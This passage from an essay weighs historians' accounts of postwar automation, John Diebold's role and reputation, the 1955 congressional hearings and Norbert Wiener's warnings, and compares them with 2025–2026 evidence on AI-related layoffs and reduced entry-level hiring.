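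The argument applies more directly to retraining, which Diebold wanted American industry to expand. Resnikoff objects that retraining treats unemployment as a defect in the worker. In 1959 the meatpacking company Armour and two unions set up a committee to retrain or relocate workers who had lost their jobs, many of them Black. Ralph Helstein, the president of one of the unions, later said that the committee had trained people "so that they could be unemployed at a higher level of skill". Froomkin reports better results at companies that retrained their own employees for new jobs in the same business. Those employees had jobs to move into, while Armour was closing plants.

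### Lost jobs or harder jobs

Noble and Resnikoff seem to disagree about whether the machines replaced workers. Noble's refinery figures show a large fall in production jobs. In *Progress without People*, a later book based partly on talks to labor audiences, he calls the preceding decade "a catastrophe for labour". Resnikoff often found that automated work needed as many people as before.

They were partly looking at different industries. Resnikoff himself says that employers cut jobs in car making, coal mining and meatpacking while offices added them. He also told the journalist Marta Checa, in *Workers must challenge the narrative of tech progress* (2025), that machines do replace labor, though employers also use them to move work elsewhere or make people work harder.

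The job losses that would concern Noble and the faster work that would concern Resnikoff can happen in the same shop. Charles Killingsworth observed in *Industrial Relations and Automation* (1962) that automation sometimes eliminates a whole job but more often removes part of several jobs, and employers can then combine what is left. Suppose a machine takes over half the work of three people on eight-hour shifts. Twelve hours of work remain, enough for one and a half people at the old pace. If the employer keeps only one of them, still on an eight-hour shift, that person must work 50 percent faster. Two jobs are gone, but the machine accounts for only one and a half of them, and the faster pace accounts for the other half.

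Some of the jobs a plant loses may also have moved elsewhere. Denby reported in *New Lay-Offs for '61* that employment at Chrysler's Mack Avenue plant in Detroit fell from about 30,000 in 1955 to fewer than 3,000 in 1960. The company had also moved body assembly to another plant, where it later laid off most of the transferred workers. These totals cannot separate the effects of machines, relocation and speedup.

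The two historians do conflict over Resnikoff's strongest claim, made in his Zócalo essay, that automation has always meant "the mechanized squeezing of workers, not their replacement". Froomkin describes a pipe mill where a new production line cut the men needed from 20 to 9 and raised output fourfold. Each man was producing about nine times as much, which no manager could have achieved through speedup alone. Noble's refineries are another counterexample, since supervisors could run them without the usual workforce.

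Resnikoff's argument is stronger when he says that employers often combined new machines with speedup and credited only the machines, which Noble could accept. How often this happened is a separate question, and Andrew Russell, in his review of *Labor's End*, warns readers not to expect data on the adoption of tools in a book about public argument.

Froomkin's productivity figures partly support Resnikoff's view that automation did not mark a new era. Output per hour of production work in American manufacturing grew by 3.9 percent a year from 1948 to 1961, compared with 4.6 percent a year in the 1920s. But machines could replace people even if they were no more revolutionary than earlier ones. Noble has more reason than Resnikoff to care about the differences between machines, because his case against managers depends on their having rejected a workable design.

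### What can be said for Diebold

Diebold could object that much of the evidence from Detroit did not concern true automation because, as Bassett and Roberts report, he regarded the transfer devices in car plants as mere mechanization. His examples of true automation were the oil refinery and the computerized office, so a faster assembly line is poor evidence against what he recommended. The objection does not apply to Bright's findings about self-correcting machinery or to Roberge's office, which used computers of the kind he promoted.

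Studies of how workers felt support Diebold better. Froomkin found that workers were often apprehensive before and during a changeover, but were as satisfied as before, or more so, once the new equipment was running smoothly. The work was less tiring, and many enjoyed the prestige of a new plant. Some complained of strain or isolation, and older workers were often reluctant to give up skills they had spent years acquiring. Most of the new jobs were still semi-skilled, so the findings are better evidence that automation made work more comfortable than that it made work more skilled.

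Machines could also keep people away from danger. Producers of nuclear materials had relied on automatic lines since 1942, because nobody could survive handling radioactive products in large quantities. Resnikoff told Checa it is "obviously a good thing" when a machine makes a job safer, and gave mining as an example of work that is hard to make humane.

Bank tellers are a later example of workers whose job came to require more skill. Cash machines took over part of their work, but the economist James Bessen, writing for the IMF (2015), found that the rest became more valuable. Tellers spent less time handling cash and more time dealing with customers, especially small businesses whose needs a machine could not meet. This is close to what Diebold hoped for, although the tellers also had to sell financial products.

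Evidence from the whole economy also supports Diebold more than evidence from individual plants does. Seymour Wolfbein (1962), an official at the US Labor Department, thought automation had helped speed up the growth of higher-skilled work in the 1950s. Froomkin was more doubtful, because about 60 percent of the increase in professional workers came in fields such as education, welfare and defense. Later researchers often found deskilling in production jobs, but little change or a gradual rise in skill across all occupations. Both results can be true if the skilled jobs appear in other firms and go to other people. Diebold would then be right about the average skill level, even though a machinist who had become a machine operator would be worse off.

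*Automation Doesn't Have to Mean Unemployment and Misery* (2022), Jacobin's review of Resnikoff's book, argues that automation can create dignified jobs when workers have the power to insist on them. Froomkin's comparison of industries fits this view. Managers on the docks, on the railroads and in steel had earlier lost the right to assign work as they pleased, and they had to make substantial concessions to get the unions to agree to new methods. Managers in car making, meatpacking and textiles had kept that right and could impose the changes more easily.

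## Jobs, from the 1955 hearings to AI, and how Diebold is remembered

The argument over whether automation would leave enough work began before Diebold had published anything. On 13 August 1949 Norbert Wiener, whom Diebold would soon consult for his student report, wrote to Walter Reuther, president of the United Auto Workers. Wiener said he had tried repeatedly to reach the labor movement about automatic machinery and had refused a company's request for advice on automating its work (Wiener, 1949, *Father of Cybernetics Norbert Wiener's Letter to UAW President Walter Reuther*).

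Wiener expected that combining computing machines with production machinery would lead to "the factory without employees". In *Were the Luddites right?*, Bailey quotes his warning that "in the hands of the present industrial set-up" the resulting unemployment "can only be disastrous". Wiener guessed, in a passage reprinted by Portside, that the crisis would come in ten to twenty years, but that a war could bring it within two. According to Time magazine, he reasoned that factories would install machines to replace the men in the services, and keep using the machines afterwards because they were cheaper.

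Wiener objected partly to who would own the machines. He suggested that the union might help produce them and secure the profits for workers, an option that Diebold's advice to managers left out. Nothing came of the suggestion, and according to *Norbert Wiener on automation and unemployment*, he came away frustrated, suspecting that labor leaders had a limited view of what was coming.

### The hearings of 1955

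Reuther testified before Congress's Joint Committee on the Economic Report early in 1955. According to Time's *The Full Measure* (1955), he described an engine-block line on which 41 workers did a job that had once taken 117. He predicted that electronic controls would run entire plants and offices, and warned that without government planning the country could drift into "mass unemployment and catastrophic depression".

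In his example, each worker on the new line produced nearly three times as much as before, so the company could keep all 117 busy only by selling nearly three times as many engines. Benjamin Fairless, the chairman of U.S. Steel, told a business audience the next day that such growth was already happening. He said the number of car workers had doubled in 14 years, and the number of telephone operators had risen by 79 percent between 1940 and 1950 even as companies installed dial phones. Fairless called the fears "just plain silly". But his figures start around 1940, before the United States had fully recovered from the Depression, so some of the growth he credited to mechanization was part of that recovery.

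In March the committee appointed a subcommittee to study automation, and the subcommittee held nine days of hearings that October. Reuther testified again. Diebold, the first witness, agreed with Fairless that the fear of mass unemployment was unwarranted, but he shared Reuther's desire for planning and his view that industry offered too little retraining. Reuther wanted government planning to prevent unemployment, while Diebold wanted it chiefly to promote automation and help the country use it well.

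The subcommittee, under Representative Wright Patman of Texas, readily accepted this middle position. In the Joint Committee on the Economic Report's *Automation and Technological Change* (1955), the subcommittee noted that no witness, from labor or management, had opposed automation. It called for no broad new economic legislation, because the Employment Act of 1946 already committed the government to high employment. It mainly recommended keeping the economy prosperous so that people who lost one job could find another.

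The subcommittee was less complacent about who would suffer. Middle-aged workers might suddenly find their skills obsolete, and diesel locomotives had already contributed to persistent unemployment in the railroad town of Altoona, Pennsylvania. The subcommittee wanted employers to count the costs of displacement and retraining against their savings from automation, but it did not propose requiring them to pay. It concluded that the problems were "by no means negligible nor settled".

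Making automatic machinery would create jobs, as the optimists often argued, but the members also thought it unwise to assume that these would be enough, since the newest industries tended to be highly automated themselves. They put more faith in the services that grow up around a new product, such as local television repair. The labor force was growing by more than 750,000 people a year, and if automation turned out to be reducing these new entrants' chances of finding jobs, the members' view of its significance "would have to be greatly revised".

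### The 1960s

Congress returned to the subject in 1960 and published a follow-up volume, *New Views on Automation*. Diebold's testimony that year included a worry about foreign rivals that was already in the 1955 report, which cited evidence that the Soviet Union was graduating engineers at nearly twice the American rate. The Senate hearings published as *Nation's Manpower Revolution* include a letter from Diebold about a proposed national commission on automation, dated 22 June 1964, alongside letters from a machinists' union president and the chairman of United Aircraft. Congress created the commission that August, with Reuther among its members. In 1966 the commission reported that technology "eliminates jobs, not work".

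Ben Seligman, a labor economist writing in the 1960s, distrusted the reassuring employment totals, arguing that government hiring hid the loss of private jobs. If factories shed 100,000 workers while schools and military bases hire 100,000, total employment does not change, but private industry has absorbed none of the displaced workers. His argument fits Froomkin's finding that most of the new professional work came in fields such as education and defense.

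Seligman's objection weakens Diebold's stated reason for optimism, which was that producing advanced technology would itself create the new and better jobs. A country with more children needs more teachers whether or not its factories automate. But teaching jobs are still jobs, so the objection does not show that displaced workers stayed unemployed.

Wiener's twenty-year forecast ended in 1969, when American unemployment averaged 3.5 percent. Bailey concludes that the mass unemployment Wiener predicted did not occur. But *Norbert Wiener on automation and unemployment* reports that more than a million factory workers lost their jobs in a first wave that began in the 1960s, including 160,000 members of Reuther's union. The low unemployment of 1969 also came during the Vietnam War, when the armed forces and their suppliers employed millions, so it does not show how many people private industry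 would have employed without the war.

### Why there were still jobs

The economist David Autor gave a now-standard explanation in *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?* (2015). Most jobs consist of several tasks, and a machine usually takes over only some of them. The remaining tasks can become more valuable, because the machine's cheap output is of little use without them.

A clerk might spend half the day looking up records and the other half advising customers. If a computer does all the looking up, the clerk can advise twice as many people. The office can also charge less, which attracts more customers. If the number of customers doubles, the office needs as many clerks as before. If it triples, the office needs 50 percent more clerks. If it grows by only 50 percent, a quarter of the clerks are surplus.

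Autor's best-known example is the bank teller. The number of cash machines in the United States quadrupled between 1995 and 2010, to about 400,000. Each branch needed fewer tellers, but branches became cheaper to run and banks opened more of them. The number of tellers rose from about 500,000 in 1980 to about 550,000 in 2010, although the labor force grew faster. When goods become cheaper, people can also spend the savings elsewhere, which raises demand in other industries. Farming's share of American employment fell from 41 percent in 1900 to 2 percent in 2000 without a matching rise in unemployment.

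This is a more careful version of the optimism of the 1950s. Autor did not think that every worker gains. Someone who does only the task the machine takes over is likely to lose, and a job that many people can quickly learn may expand without paying better. His argument also assumed that programmers could automate only what they could spell out in rules. Like Noble's machinists, people know much that they cannot spell out, such as how to recognize a face or write a persuasive paragraph.

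### Whether AI changes the answer

AI systems learn from examples, so they can often do such tasks without anyone writing down the rules. Autor discussed this possibility in 2015 but did not expect it to transform work soon. If a machine can both look up the records and advise the customer, no task is left for the clerk that the machine could make more valuable. New demand would then have to create different jobs, and AI might be able to do those too.

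The data from 2025 and 2026 cannot yet fully test this possibility, since AI has reached only some industries. The most widely quoted figure is the number of layoffs that companies blame on AI. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, reports that the investment bank Goldman Sachs found 208,000 of them between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. Its economists included a cut only if the company announced it and named AI as the reason, so they would miss a firm that quietly stopped hiring.

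The figure also depends on companies giving the true reason, and "AI" can mean more than one thing. Andy Challenger, whose outplacement firm keeps a similar tally, said in April that the money for the roles was going to AI, whether or not AI was replacing the jobs. A company may dismiss people to pay for computing equipment before any machine can do their work. The monthly numbers seem to reflect changes in how employers explain cuts more than steady technical progress. By Challenger's count, employers blamed AI for 38,579 cuts in May 2026 and only 1,265 in October, although use of AI in American workplaces was still growing.

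Goldman's other estimates come closer to measuring AI's effect on jobs. Using a model, it estimated that as of June the net effect was about 11,000 fewer jobs a month in the industries AI affects, more than twice the average in the layoff count. It also found weaker payroll growth and higher unemployment in industries where more firms had adopted AI. But industries also differ in other ways. Technology companies, for example, adopted AI early but had also hired heavily during the pandemic.

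Goldman weighs these losses against an estimated 319,000 construction jobs above trend since 2022 in work exposed to data centers, the buildings that house AI's computers. These jobs end when the buildings are finished, and few graphic designers will move into them. They may be holding up total employment while the jobs most exposed to automation shrink, as Seligman thought government hiring did in the 1960s.

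Another recent study looked for slower hiring, which does not appear in layoff counts. The Burning Glass Institute, a labor research group, and RAISE US estimated that the country had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have had if the growth of 2005 to 2019 had continued. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, quote the researchers as saying that the missing workers are "not being hired in the first place". White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs.

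Such a gap measures the distance from a trend but cannot identify the cause. The researchers themselves mention higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom. Their figures on job advertisements are more informative. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of postings was 3 to 8 percent below its 2021 to 2026 average, while across the whole economy it had hardly changed.

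In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford went further toward isolating the effect of AI by using payroll records to compare workers within the same firms. Employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 percent relative to those less exposed. A bad year for a company would affect both groups, so it cannot easily explain the difference. High interest rates could still explain it if they led firms to cut back on software projects in particular. Faisal (2026) reports in *Goldman Sachs Counts 208,000 AI-Linked Layoffs Since 2023* that a Stanford study from August 2026 put the shortfall at about 19 percent.

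These are the new entrants whose prospects the 1955 subcommittee said it would watch. Its concern for older workers has also proved relevant. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*, reports that workers aged 35 and over are hurt most by AI layoffs and that their job searches last about five weeks longer.

In August, Goldman described AI's effects on jobs as "limited to a narrow set of industries and workers" (Wilkins, *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*, 2026). Autor's theory allows for losses on this scale. But the bank's economist Joseph Briggs has found that companies historically put off automation layoffs until downturns (Lichtenberg, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*, 2026). The subcommittee had similarly warned that its hearings were taking place in prosperous times and that a recession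 could greatly magnify the problem. The absence of mass unemployment in 2026 is therefore only moderately reassuring.

Resnikoff's complaint that machines bring harder work has a modern counterpart too. Wilkins cites the workplace analytics company ActivTrak, which found that people who use AI on the job work 90 minutes more a day than those who do not, though this may be because busy people are more likely to use it.

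### What can be traced to Diebold

Documents show that Diebold gave "automation" a wider meaning, testified to Congress, and advised clients such as the Bowery Savings Bank, whose customers used the results. He also discussed retraining, new jobs and national competitiveness seventy years before this debate, but the documents don't show that he shaped much of it. The historians Noble, Resnikoff, and Bassett and Roberts all cite him, mostly as an example of how automation's promoters thought, but their citations don't show that he persuaded anyone.

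Even the report on the 1955 hearings does not establish Diebold's influence, though he may well have helped to shape its definition of automation. The subcommittee first offered a definition close to Ford's, "the automatic handling of parts between progressive production processes". It then suggested that feedback was the essential element, and insisted that automation was more than an extension of mechanization. Diebold had made both points, but the report names him only in the list of witnesses, while it quotes several others by name, including the engineer Vannevar Bush. Many engineers were also familiar with feedback by then.

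The connection to AI is even weaker. Irwin and Brown describe an essay by Gene Sperling, an economic adviser to three presidents, who wants the government to put full employment ahead of cash payments to people who lose their jobs. This is close to the subcommittee's main recommendation, but Irwin, Brown and Lichtenberg don't mention Diebold. A consultant who tells a company to redesign its work around AI, instead of adding AI to its old procedures, is making an argument much like Diebold's, but could have learned it from watching a piecemeal project fail. Bassett and Roberts compare the automation debates of Diebold's time with those of the present, but this doesn't show that the present debates grew out of the earlier ones.

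### How he is remembered

When Diebold died in December 2005, the headline of his *New York Times* obituary called him "a Visionary of the Computer Age". A later book chapter calls him unusually prescient. Both descriptions have some basis, since he was early to recommend computers to businesses.

But praise for foresight usually rests on the predictions that came true, and Bright's findings on skill count against one of Diebold's. Diebold was also paid to bring about some of what he predicted. The Bowery system was his firm's work, so its success is as much evidence of his ability to sell and organize a project as of his foresight. And someone can correctly predict the office computer without considering working conditions, such as whether the clerks who enter its data will get coffee breaks.

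Andrew Goffey is less enthusiastic in *Automation Anxieties and Infrastructural Technologies* (2019), using Diebold as an example of how claims of technological revolution recur. The criticism is useful against anyone who treats a consultant's excitement as evidence of a historical turning point, because such claims are weak evidence by themselves if promoters make them in every generation.

Treating Diebold as one case of a recurring type overlooks what was particular to him, such as his insistence on redesigning the product. It also does not show which of the promises came true. Computers spread through offices much as Diebold hoped, but factories without workers remained rare for decades after he wrote about them.
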